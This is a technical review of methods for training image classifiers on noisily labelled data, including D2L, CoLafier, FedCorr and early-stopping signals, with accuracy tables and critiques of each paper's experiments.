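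The same reasoning helps explain why bootstrapping with fixed proportions is weaker. Hard bootstrapping always weights the given label at 0.8, well above 0.5, and *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* reports that a fixed weight does not stop the network from fitting noisy labels. Once D2L has started mixing, its label weight is below 0.8 from epoch 27 of 120 onward, unless the LID score reaches a new minimum.

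When the label's weight is low, training reinforces the network's mistakes on correctly labelled images. With a label weight of 0.37, for example, the network's wrong prediction makes up 63% of the target. D2L cannot avoid this because it uses one weight for all images. The 2019 bootstrapping paper instead gives each image its own weight, so labels that are probably correct keep most of their weight.

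### Accuracy on four datasets

Ma and colleagues tested D2L on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with correct labels and with 20%, 40% and 60% symmetric noise. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and used the 6-layer, 12-layer and 44-layer networks from their earlier LID measurements on the other three. They ran every experiment five times, drawing new starting weights and label noise each time. On each dataset, the methods differed only in the loss.

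Ma and colleagues compared Dimensionality-Driven Learning with ordinary cross-entropy training, forward and backward correction, and hard and soft bootstrapping, using the settings from the baselines' original papers. The table gives the mean test accuracy they report for the noisy runs, in per cent. It omits backward correction and soft bootstrapping, which never ranked first or second.

| Dataset | Noise | Cross-entropy | Hard bootstrapping | Forward correction | D2L |
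|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20% | 88.02 | 87.69 | 96.45 | 98.84 |
| MNIST | 40% | 68.46 | 69.49 | 94.90 | 98.49 |
| MNIST | 60% | 45.51 | 50.45 | 82.88 | 94.73 |
| SVHN | 20% | 79.10 | 81.21 | 85.51 | 87.63 |
| SVHN | 40% | 62.92 | 63.25 | 79.09 | 82.68 |
| SVHN | 60% | 38.54 | 47.61 | 62.57 | 80.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 81.52 | 81.19 | 84.61 | 85.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 73.51 | 76.67 | 82.84 | 83.36 |
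| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 67.03 | 70.57 | 72.41 | 72.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 52.88 | 58.49 | 60.25 | 62.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 42.85 | 44.41 | 51.27 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 30.09 | 36.65 | 41.22 | 42.27 |

D2L had the highest accuracy in all twelve noisy settings. Its largest lead over the second-best method was on SVHN at 60% noise, where it reached 80.9%, compared with 62.6% for forward correction and 38.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, it reached 83.4%, compared with 82.8% for forward correction and 73.5% for ordinary training.

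On CIFAR-10, D2L's lead over forward correction was about half a percentage point at every noise rate. At 60% noise, the lead was 0.43 points and the standard deviations over the five runs were 0.3 and 0.4, so it may be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the lead was between 0.7 and 2 points. Ma and colleagues write that the gap between D2L and its rivals widens as the noise rate goes from 20% to 60%. D2L's lead over forward correction does widen on the digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

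They also write that D2L consistently did better than its rivals at all noise rates. But with correct labels, forward correction was ahead by 0.02 points on MNIST and by 0.86 points on CIFAR-10, where soft bootstrapping was also slightly ahead. These gaps matter little for a method meant for noisy labels. A more important practical difference is that forward correction needs to know or estimate how often each class receives each wrong label, and D2L does not.

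### Dimension, class boundaries and sensitivity

On CIFAR-10 with 40% and 60% label noise, D2L gave lower LID scores than the other methods, except for backward correction at 60%, which underfitted. D2L also gave a much lower critical sample ratio, a measure from Arpit and colleagues of how many data points lie close to a class boundary. Ma and colleagues conclude that D2L learns simpler functions and that simpler functions generalize better. But both results would also follow if the network had fitted fewer wrong labels for any reason, since fitting wrong labels forces extra boundaries between similar images.

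They also plotted the representations of 500 airplane and 500 cat images from CIFAR-10 after training with 60% label noise. They used t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. With ordinary training, correctly labelled and mislabelled images overlapped. With D2L, the two classes were clearly separate, and the mislabelled images formed small scattered clusters away from the correctly labelled ones.

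Whether these clusters are a good sign depends on which images they contain. The paper describes the mislabelled points as members of each class that received a wrong label. If so, a network unaffected by the wrong labels would place mislabelled airplanes among the other airplanes, and separate clusters would suggest that the wrong labels were still affecting it. The slides by Ma and colleagues instead describe the clusters as noisy samples from nine different classes. If these are images of other things labelled "airplane", they should be separate from the real airplanes.

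D2L's accuracy depended little on the number of neighbours $k$ or the number of batches on all four datasets. This makes D2L easier to use, but it is weak evidence that the LID score is responsible for the accuracy. Changing $k$ affects both scores in the ratio, so the ratio may hardly change, and the $i/T$ part of the formula does not depend on $k$. If the epoch number determined most of the correction, accuracy would be equally insensitive to $k$. Varying the window $w$, the threshold of two standard deviations and the $i/T$ schedule would be more informative, but the paper reports no such tests.

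### Comparisons missing from the experiments

None of the methods compared with D2L stopped training early. On CIFAR-10, they all lost much of their test accuracy late in training, so part of D2L's final advantage is accuracy they would have kept by stopping at their peak. Ma and colleagues' explanation of the LID curves implies that stopping early helps, because it leaves a mislabelled image among others of its true class. An obvious baseline would be ordinary training that stops when the LID test detects a rise and keeps the previous epoch's weights. Any gain D2L showed over that baseline would come from the mixed targets.

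The paper also has no experiment that separates the effect of the LID ratio from that of the schedule. The closest comparison is with hard bootstrapping, which scored 6.7 points lower than D2L on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise. But D2L also starts mixing later, restores earlier network weights, gives the prediction much more weight by the end, and adjusts that weight to the LID score. Any of these differences could account for the gap. Setting the ratio to 1 after the turning point would show what the measured rise in LID contributes to the mixture, and starting the same schedule at a fixed epoch would show whether LID is useful for timing.

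*Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) also starts from the observation that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, but it changes the loss on a schedule, without measuring dimension. It favours fitting the data early in training and gradually shifts toward a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, while the weight of an added bootstrapping term grows from zero to a chosen maximum. A time-based schedule is therefore a realistic alternative to D2L, but this method cannot replace the missing experiment because it changes the rest of the loss too.

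The experiments also did not vary regularization. All methods used weight decay and batch normalization (which rescales activations within each batch), plus random shifts and flips of the images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Luo and colleagues describe a late rise in the LID score as typical of poorly regularized networks. If stronger regularization removed the rise, D2L might never detect a turning point, and training would continue with ordinary cross-entropy. Ma and colleagues leave the effects of data augmentation, batch normalization and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) to future work.

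Ma and colleagues also tested only symmetric noise, citing earlier evidence that it is harder to handle than noise confined to certain classes, and they list asymmetric noise as an open issue. For D2L, symmetric noise may be the easier case, because the method relies on the network's predictions. At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, 40% of airplanes keep the right label and each of the nine wrong labels goes to only 6.7% of them. The right label is six times as common as any other, so the network can still learn it. If 40% of trucks are labeled "automobile", the right label is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one. The network is then more likely to predict "automobile" for a truck, and mixing that prediction with the wrong label would not correct it.

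## Using the dimension of single examples or data holders to find wrong labels

D2L gives every label the same weight within an epoch. If mislabelled images are outliers with high LID estimates of their own, a training scheme could reduce the weight of only their labels. Several methods use LID in this way, either for single examples or for all the data of one data holder.

A dimension estimate at a single point is much less reliable than an average over many points. With 20 neighbours, the estimate at one point has a standard deviation of about 24% of its value from chance alone, and most of this variation cancels in an average of 1,280 estimates. Estimates from small batches also usually reflect the whole cloud of points instead of the surroundings of one point (Oria and Xu, 2026). The estimate at a point may still be higher when its label is wrong, but that needs testing.

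### Flipped labels in support vector machines

*Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) weights single examples by LID to protect support vector machines, which are trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. An attacker can shift that boundary a long way by flipping a few well-chosen training labels.

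Weerasinghe and colleagues compute LID from distances in the transformed space where the classifier draws its boundary. They then divide the probability of an example's LID among untouched examples by its probability among attacked ones. This ratio sets a weight $\beta_i$ that caps the example's influence on the boundary at $C\beta_i$, where $C$ is a constant for the whole dataset. The defence lowered error rates by 10% on average. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method used three label-dependent variants of LID and was tested on five datasets and five ways of choosing which labels to flip.

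### CoLafier: the label as an input

Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner (2024) applied the idea to deep networks in *CoLafier*. They overlook the 2020 work on support vector machines when they write that nobody had used LID to detect mislabelled examples before.

CoLafier trains two subnetworks. One is an ordinary classifier that receives only the image, and it is the one that people use after training. The other, the discriminator, receives the image $x$ together with its given label $\tilde y$. It turns each into a vector and adds the two:

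$$z(x,\tilde y) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(g(x) + e(\tilde y)\big)$$

Here $g$ is an image network, $e$ assigns one learned vector to each class, and LayerNorm rescales the sum. A final layer predicts the given label from $z$.

The discriminator could predict the label perfectly by copying the input label. To prevent that, each image goes through a second time with a random different label, and the discriminator must still predict the original one. If both passes count equally, a discriminator that ignored the image could do no better than give the input label a probability of one half.

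The LID estimate for each example comes from $z$ and uses the other examples in a batch of 128. Wrong labels should raise this estimate, as a rough count suggests. If 50% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong at random, a correctly labelled cat shares its batch with about six other cats labelled "cat", while a cat labelled "dog" shares its batch with an average of 0.7 other cats labelled "dog". The mislabelled cat's neighbours are therefore all fairly far away, which makes its estimate high.

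Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner recorded the estimates at every epoch on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and with 20% and 40% instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of each wrong label depends on the image. In all three cases, mislabelled examples tended to have higher scores than correctly labelled ones. The paper shows this in histograms but gives no detection rate or other measure of how much the two groups overlap.

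The histograms also leave out asymmetric noise. If 40% of trucks have the label "automobile", a mislabelled truck shares its batch with about five other mislabelled trucks, and a correctly labelled one with about eight other correctly labelled trucks. Both would have close neighbours, so their scores should differ less under this kind of noise.

### From LID scores to weights and new labels

After 15 epochs of ordinary training, CoLafier uses the scores to set the weights of the training examples. It alters each image in two random ways and computes a LID score for each version, or view. It then converts each score into a number between 0 and 1:

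$$w = \frac{q_{\text{high}} - \mathrm{LID}}{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}}$$

The value $q_{\text{low}}$ is close to the lowest score in the batch, and $w$ is clipped to between 0 and 1. At first $q_{\text{high}}$ is the 5th percentile of the batch's scores, so the 95% of the batch above it gets $w = 0$. Over 30 epochs $q_{\text{high}}$ rises to the highest score.

The two views give $w_1$ and $w_2$, from which CoLafier computes three weights that add up to 1:

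- The clean weight is the smaller of $w_1$ and $w_2$. It applies to ordinary cross-entropy.
- The hard weight is the difference between them. It applies to a loss that reacts less to unlikely labels: if the network gives the label a probability of 0.1, the correction is about a fifth as strong as under cross-entropy.
- The noisy weight is the smaller of $1-w_1$ and $1-w_2$. It applies to a loss on images pasted together from two examples, with their labels mixed in proportion. For the discriminator, it also applies to a penalty on predictions that change with the input label.

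For example, an image with $w_1 = 0.9$ and $w_2 = 0.6$ has a clean weight of 0.6, a hard weight of 0.3 and a noisy weight of 0.1.

This scheme doesn't require the noise rate, because it compares each score only with others in the batch. But the example with the highest score gets $w = 0$ even if every label in the batch is right. This does limited harm because examples with a high noisy weight still take part in training.

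CoLafier can also replace a label. It feeds the classifier's predicted label to the discriminator and computes a LID score for the image with that label. The given and predicted labels each get a trust value, equal to the label's rescaled LID score multiplied by $(2-\Delta)/2$. The disagreement $\Delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two subnetworks' class probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

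Suppose that the given label "dog" has a rescaled score of 0.3 and a disagreement of 1, while the predicted label "cat" has a rescaled score of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.2. The trust values are then 0.15 for "dog" and 0.72 for "cat". CoLafier changes the label to "cat" for the next epoch if, in both views, the classifier predicts "cat" and the trust value for "cat" is above 0.1 and higher than the one for "dog".

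### CoLafier's accuracy and ablations

Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner tested CoLafier on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise and on CIFAR-10N, which has human labels. The "aggregate" labels in CIFAR-10N combine the answers of three annotators, and the "random" labels come from one annotator per image. The "worst" labels use a wrong answer wherever an annotator gave one, so about 40% of them are wrong. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. DISC is a 2023 method that selects and corrects examples individually.

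| Noise | Cross-entropy | Best of the other rivals | DISC | CoLafier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 83.31 | 95.27 | 95.99 | 95.32 |
| Symmetric 50% | 56.41 | 94.75 | 95.03 | 93.64 |
| Symmetric 80% | 18.52 | 81.86 | 81.84 | 84.42 |
| Asymmetric 40% | 77.06 | 91.88 | 94.20 | 94.67 |
| Instance-dependent 20% | 83.93 | 92.95 | 96.34 | 95.73 |
| Instance-dependent 40% | 67.64 | 94.99 | 95.27 | 94.66 |
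| Instance-dependent 60% | 43.83 | 89.30 | 91.15 | 92.45 |
| Human, aggregate | 87.77 | 95.25 | 95.96 | 95.74 |
| Human, random | 85.02 | 94.45 | 95.33 | 95.21 |
| Human, worst | 77.69 | 91.66 | 90.20 | 92.65 |

CoLafier had the highest accuracy in four of the ten settings, including the noisiest setting for each kind of noise, and DISC was ahead in the other six. CoLafier came fourth at 50% symmetric noise, although the paper states that it always ranked in the top three under symmetric and asymmetric noise.

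The method's lead at high noise may come partly from the settings used for its rivals. Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner reran two strong rivals, DISC and DivideMix, with settings suited to medium noise, arguing that users rarely know the noise rate. For the methods they ran, they also averaged the three best test accuracies reached during training, so the figures do not show whether accuracy fell later.

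*Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (2024) found that human errors were easier than artificial ones for nearly all the methods it compared in federated-learning experiments. In the CoLafier results, ordinary training also did better on human errors, scoring 77.7% on the worst human labels and 67.6% with 40% instance-dependent noise. But CoLafier and DISC scored 2 and 5 points lower on the human labels. Good results on artificial noise may therefore overstate how well such methods correct human errors.

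The ablations removed one part of CoLafier at a time, all under 40% instance-dependent noise. Accuracy dropped from 94.7% to 84.3% with one view instead of two, to 91.4% without the noisy loss and to 93.6% without the hard loss. The large effect of the second view is consistent with single LID estimates being unreliable. But every variant still used LID to set the weights and update the labels, so the ablations don't show what LID contributes.

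### FedCorr: finding data holders with many wrong labels

In federated learning, many data holders, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. Each client trains a copy on its own examples, and a central server averages the resulting weights. A client with wrong labels, such as a hospital with careless annotators, can make the shared model less accurate, and the server can't inspect that client's labels.

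In *FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), each client sends the server one extra number, its LID score. To compute it, the client uses 20 neighbours to estimate the LID of the model's prediction vector (the list of class probabilities) for each of its examples, then averages the estimates. When the labels are right, the prediction vectors gather near the points that represent complete certainty in one class. Xu and colleagues reason that wrong labels pull individual vectors away from these points in different directions, which raises the estimate.

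FedCorr has three stages:

1. Clients train one at a time, and each takes part once per iteration. After each iteration, the server adds up every client's LID scores so far and fits two bell curves to the totals, which splits the clients into a clean and a noisy group. Each noisy client then splits its own examples in the same way, but by their loss. It replaces the labels of the examples with the highest losses by the shared model's predictions, provided that the model is confident enough.
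2. The server continues training with the clients whose estimated share of wrong labels is below 10%. The improved model then relabels more examples at the other clients.
3. All clients train on the corrected labels in the usual way.

The server uses totals because the scores from a single iteration become less informative as training continues. Xu and colleagues followed 100 clients on CIFAR-10, about 60 of them noisy. The scores of clean and noisy clients were well separated after the second and third iterations but began to overlap after the fourth. The totals stayed separate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the scores overlap because the model may gradually overfit the noise and because relabelling makes clients with few wrong labels look clean. Totals also followed each client's noise rate more closely than single-iteration scores did. However, a client who joins late has a low total,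 so the server could mistake a noisy newcomer for a clean one.

In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, 80% of the clients were noisy, and each noisy client had random labels on between half and all of its images. FedCorr reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for plain averaging and 80.6% for FedProx, which keeps each client's weights close to the shared ones. On CIFAR-100, FedCorr reached 59.1%, plain averaging 44.5% and FedProx 51.2%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop images with labels taken from the surrounding web text, where FedCorr reached 72.6% and plain averaging 70.5%.

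Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 depended on training only a few clients at a time in the first stage. In the hardest test, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.7% when Xu and colleagues dropped this schedule, but only to 88.8% when they dropped label correction. The schedule may also improve the LID scores, since a model that only a few clients have just trained reflects their data more closely. No variant chose the noisy clients by a criterion other than LID.

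Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *FNBench*, a benchmark of federated methods for noisy labels, that FedCorr's repeated LID calculations take a lot of computation. The computation grows with the square of a client's number of examples, but it should be small in these experiments because a CIFAR-10 client had about 500 images, which make about 125,000 pairs of ten-number vectors.

Jiang and colleagues also report that noisy labels caused dimensional collapse, in which representations spread over fewer linear directions. A penalty that counteracts the collapse generally made existing methods more robust. The collapse can be consistent with noisy labels raising dimension, because a few outliers can raise the average LID even while the linear spread shrinks.

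### LID compared with loss

Loss is the usual criterion for finding wrong labels. Training computes it for every example anyway, and it depends directly on the given label. FedCorr uses LID only to choose the clients, then uses loss to find their mislabelled examples.

In *FedNoRo*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared LID and loss as criteria for finding clients with noisy labels. They divided a set of brain scans with five kinds of bleeding among 20 clients and mislabeled 30 to 50% of the scans at six or eight of them. The table gives the recall (the share of noisy clients that each criterion found) and precision (the share of flagged clients that were noisy) in per cent. Logit adjustment corrects training for how common each class is at a client.

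| Criterion | Recall, 6 noisy | Precision, 6 noisy | Recall, 8 noisy | Precision, 8 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average LID | 100.0 | 54.5 | 87.5 | 63.6 |
| Average confidence | 16.7 | 8.3 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Average loss | 94.6 | 57.1 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| Average loss, logit adjustment | 100.0 | 47.1 | 89.4 | 80.5 |
| Loss per class | 97.2 | 90.6 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Loss per class, logit adjustment and rescaling | 99.7 | 98.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 |

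LID and average loss did about equally well, with LID slightly ahead on recall. Precision improved much more when Wu and colleagues computed the loss separately for each class. They did not try LID per class, so the table shows that separating the classes helps, but not that loss is a better criterion than LID.

Neither the CoLafier paper nor the FedCorr paper compares LID with loss as a criterion for finding single examples with wrong labels. CoLafier's results against DISC and DivideMix don't show which criterion is better, because the methods differ in many other ways. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) leaves out methods that, like CoLafier, need a specialized training procedure.

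Criteria that take little compute are strong baselines. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, *LiLAW* (2025) measured how often various scores rank a random mislabelled example above a random correctly labelled one. At epoch 3, the figure was 96.8% for AUM, which averages how far the network's output for the given label exceeds its highest other output, and 98.4% for one of LiLAW's own weights. Measuring CoLafier's LID scores the same way would allow a direct comparison.

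### Hard examples and rare classes

Kang, Hu and Li criticize federated methods for assuming that a high loss means a wrong label, since correctly labelled but difficult examples also have high losses, especially when clients hold different kinds of data. They propose LID as an alternative and report that it follows different trends over training for clean and mislabelled examples.

LID can have the same problem, because an unusual but correctly labelled image can also be an outlier in its class. CoLafier gives its hard weight only to images whose two views have different scores, so it treats an unusual image that scores high in both as noisy. Correctly labelled images in rare classes may also look mislabelled. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a correctly labelled member has on average only 1.3 companions in a batch of 128, not many more than a mislabelled image in the CIFAR-10 count.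 Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner tested only on CIFAR-10 images, which are evenly divided among ten classes.

The brain-scan experiment shows this kind of error for whole clients. When six clients were noisy, LID flagged all six, but also five of the 14 clean ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the false flags to differences in class mix. For example, a cancer hospital with many malignant cases can be mistaken for a noisy client if the model has learned mostly from healthy patients.

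FedCorr's accuracy averaged over classes was below that of plain averaging in every noisy setting tested. On skin images with 40% noisy clients, it was 42.5%, against 61.8% for plain averaging. Logit adjustment raised FedCorr's accuracy to 60.4%. This suggests that uneven classes caused much of the loss, though it doesn't show how much came from mistakes in choosing clients and how much from mistakes in relabelling.

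*Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (2025) assumes that complex classes have a higher intrinsic dimension, so it samples them more often or gives their errors more weight. CoLafier would instead reduce the weight of a label when the dimension is high. Although the 2025 method measures whole classes and CoLafier measures single examples, a high value alone does not show whether a class is difficult or badly labelled.

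*LiLAW*'s evidence about hard examples is inconsistent. One of its weights ranked mislabelled examples above correct ones 97% of the time, but the weight's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.31. *LiLAW* attributes the low area to the weight also ranking hard, correctly labelled examples highly. However, half of the labels were wrong, so a 97% ranking implies an area of at least about 0.89, and 0.31 is what an almost perfectly reversed ranking gives. The two measurements probably used the weight with opposite signs.

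### When the network does not receive the label

Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner gave the discriminator the label because the error is in the label, not the image. They show no scores from a network that doesn't receive the label. In an ordinary classifier, an image of a cat labelled "dog" has the same representation as it would with the right label until training on the label changes the network. LID can distinguish the two cases only after that, whereas the discriminator's input differs from the start. Sun and colleagues saw such a delay with total persistence, which separated correctly and wrongly labelled examples only later in training.

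FedCorr's model receives only images, so its results show that LID can work without the label as an input when it is averaged over a whole client. But in the 100-client test, at least half of each noisy client's images had random labels, so the contrast between noisy and clean clients was much larger than the contrast between two single examples. Kang and colleagues do report a difference between single examples in the model's deep representations.

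Representations can also reveal wrong labels without LID. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reduces the dimension of representations from a network trained on noisy data, then fits a Gaussian model to find the outliers. It reports better recall than an established method based on the network's predictions, and finds mislabelled examples even when the predictions are unreliable. Mislabelled examples may therefore be outliers in the representations of ordinary classifiers, but LID is only one way to measure how far an example lies from the others.

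## How dimension compares with other ways to decide when to stop

Several later papers compare D2L with other training methods. The scores they report for D2L reflect the whole method, so a low score may come from the mixed targets rather than the timing of the turning point. Judging LID as a stopping signal requires comparing the stopping epoch it gives with those given by other signals.

### Later scores for D2L

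Luo and colleagues copied D2L's CIFAR scores from the 2018 paper and compared them with results from other networks, as did *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020). The choice of network can explain much of the difference in scores. With correct labels, the wide residual network of Luo and colleagues had an error rate of 3.8%, against 10.6% for D2L's 12-layer network. At 40% noise, their penalty beat D2L by 11.6 points, and more than half of that lead may come from the network.

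Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, reran D2L to compare it with their own method, which selects examples by cross-validation. They train a network on half of the noisy data and keep the examples in the other half whose labels match its predictions. They swap the halves and repeat the process to find more examples. They finally train two networks mainly on the selected examples, with each network picking low-loss examples for the other. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) also appears to contain new runs of D2L, with a smaller network. Its proposed loss is cross-entropy plus a second term in which the label and the prediction swap roles.

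The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The ResNet-32 results come from Chen and colleagues, and the 8-layer results from the paper on symmetric cross-entropy.

| Noise | D2L, ResNet-32 | Cross-validated selection, ResNet-32 | D2L, 8 layers | Cross-entropy, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 86.12 | 89.71 | 81.13 | 82.96 |
| Symmetric 40% | – | – | 76.80 | 78.70 |
| Symmetric 50% | 67.39 | 84.78 | – | – |
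| Symmetric 60% | – | – | 60.67 | 66.62 |
| Symmetric 80% | 10.02 | 52.27 | 19.83 | 34.80 |
| Asymmetric 40% | 85.57 | 86.04 | 73.33 | 78.51 |

When Chen and colleagues tested D2L, its accuracy was 3.6 points below that of their selection method at 20% symmetric noise and 17.4 points below at 50%. At 50%, D2L's accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.6 points across five runs. At 80%, it did no better than guessing. D2L also overfitted late in training in all four settings, whereas Ma and colleagues had seen its accuracy level off.

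D2L's growing reliance on the network's own predictions may explain the failure at 80% noise. Li, Socher and Hoi criticize label-correction methods because poor predictions come to dominate training when noise is heavy. They add that heavy noise encourages a network to predict the same class for every image, which would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Unlike D2L, DivideMix has a penalty against this. Nobody in these comparisons checked whether D2L failed in this way.

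With the 8-layer network, D2L came last of seven methods in all eight CIFAR-10 settings. Even with correct labels, it reached only 86.7%, against 89.3% for cross-entropy. A missed turning point can't explain this, because D2L is identical to ordinary training until it detects a rise. If the implementation was correct, the restored weights or the mixed targets must have done harm. D2L did better on other datasets. At 60% noise it scored 93.6% on MNIST, where cross-entropy scored 46.5%, and 35.3% on CIFAR-100, where cross-entropy scored 25.4%. (Its scores at 40% noise on both datasets match the 2018 figures to the second decimal, so the paper may have copied some of them.)

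With asymmetric noise, D2L was within half a point of the best method in one set of runs and five points below cross-entropy in the other. The amount of noise does not explain the lower score. Chen and colleagues define asymmetric noise as affecting every class, while the runs with the 8-layer network changed labels in only five of the ten classes, or about 20% of all labels. The network, optimizer and weight decay also differed, so it is unclear whether D2L has a particular problem with asymmetric noise.

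D2L trailed the selection methods of its time by less when the labelling errors were real. Chen and colleagues trained on 50 classes of WebVision, whose images were found by searching the web for ImageNet's class names. D2L reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for their own method and 63.6% for Co-teaching, the selection method they built on. On Clothing1M, *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* reports 69.5% for D2L, 68.8% for cross-entropy and 71.0% for its own loss. Those runs lasted only ten epochs, so with a window of five epochs, D2L would not start testing for a turning point until training was half over.

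DivideMix later did much better, with 77.3% on the same WebVision classes and 74.8% on Clothing1M. In every epoch, it fits two bell curves to the losses of the training examples. It discards the labels of examples that probably belong to the high-loss group, but still trains on those images as unlabelled data. Two networks train side by side, and each divides the data for the other. Some more recent methods, such as CoLafier (2024), use dimension.

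### What a perfect stopping point is worth

Li, Socher and Hoi report each method's test accuracy at its best epoch and its average over the last ten epochs. The difference is the accuracy that could be gained by stopping at the best epoch. The table gives both figures in per cent for 50% symmetric noise, where the replacement labels are drawn from all classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
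|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.4 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 37.3 |
| Bootstrapping | 79.8 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 37.3 |
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 94.4 | 74.6 | 74.2 |

Stopping at the best epoch would add 21.5 points to the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10. At that epoch, bootstrapping and forward correction have almost no advantage over cross-entropy, which is why the lack of an early-stopping baseline matters so much for D2L. DivideMix hardly needs a stopping signal, and it still scores 15 points higher than ordinary training stopped at its best epoch. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, cross-entropy peaked at 62.0% and ended at 61.8%, so stopping early would have gained almost nothing.

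### Accuracy on a small clean set

The most direct method is to measure accuracy after every epoch on correctly labelled examples held out of training, and keep the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy. This works for any kind of noise because it estimates test accuracy, and with enough clean examples it would pick nearly the best epoch. With few examples the estimate is imprecise. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 250 examples and 1.3 with 1,000. Comparisons between epochs are somewhat more precise because they use the same examples.

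A clean validation set requires checked labels. Clothing1M comes with 14,000 manually checked images for validation, but many datasets have none. Clean examples can also be used to weight the training examples, as well as to choose an epoch. Luo and colleagues describe a method that does this weighting with 1,000 clean examples, though their own penalty did better on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise without any.

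### Accuracy on held-out noisy labels

People without clean labels can set aside part of the noisy data and measure how often the network's predictions match those labels. Suppose that the network assigns a share $a$ of unseen examples to their true class, and that symmetric noise has changed a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels among $c$ classes. The expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}$$

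The first term counts correct predictions on examples that kept their label, and the second counts wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label. Their sum rises with $a$ as long as the true label remains the most common one, so it peaks at the same epoch as the true accuracy, apart from chance variation.

Noise in the held-out labels makes the peak in measured accuracy harder to detect. With ten classes and 40% noise, a drop in true accuracy from 80% to 70% lowers the measured accuracy from 48.9% to 43.3%. At 80% noise, the same drop lowers it by only 1.1 points, while the standard error with 2,500 held-out images is about 0.7 points. Asymmetric noise can also shrink the drop. If 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile" and the network starts to classify another 10% of trucks as automobiles, the measured accuracy on trucks falls by only two points.

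An analysis by Chen and colleagues gives the value at the end of this decline. They argue that a large network trained until it converges on noisy labels makes the same kinds of errors on new data, at the same rates. Its true accuracy is then $1-\varepsilon$, and substituting this for $a$ gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{c-1}$$

At 40% noise, the formula gives 37.8%, about 11 points below the value for a network with a true accuracy of 80%. Results from a 110-layer residual network, trained on half of CIFAR-10 and tested on the other half, followed the formula closely.

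However, the held-out examples can't be used for training. One can use them to choose the stopping epoch and then retrain on all the data, but this doubles the work, and the best epoch may be different in the second run.

### Changes in the network's predictions

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, proposed a signal called Label Wave that needs neither clean labels nor held-out data. After each epoch $t$, one records the predicted class $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ of every training example and counts how many predictions have changed since the previous epoch:

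$$\mathrm{PC}_t = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t} \neq \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\big]$$

The method averages the count over the last few epochs to smooth it. It stops training once the average has gone a set number of checks without a new low, then returns the weights from the lowest point. Smoothing delays the minimum slightly. If the counts in five successive epochs are 9,000, 6,000, 5,000, 5,500 and 6,200, the lowest count is in the third epoch, but the lowest two-epoch average is in the fourth.

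Predictions settle while the network learns the real pattern. When it begins to fit wrong labels, its predictions become less stable, even for correctly labelled examples. The number of predictions that change between epochs falls again later, as the network memorizes individual labels, so the method has to stop at the first minimum. Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. After the point of lowest test error, the network misclassified more than half of the correctly labelled training examples at least once in eight consecutive epochs. They kept the learning rate constant, so a cut in the rate cannot explain the turning point, though it might explain the one in the LID curves.

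The table compares stopping by Label Wave with stopping by held-out accuracy, for ordinary cross-entropy training with 40% symmetric label noise. The values are test accuracy (%) at the chosen epoch.

| How the epoch was chosen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 5% held-out data | 80.29 | 49.69 |
| Accuracy on 10% held-out data | 79.93 | 48.42 |
| Accuracy on 20% held-out data | 78.94 | 45.96 |
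| Accuracy on 30% held-out data | 77.38 | 43.65 |
| Label Wave | 81.61 | 50.96 |
| Best epoch by test accuracy | 81.76 | 51.05 |

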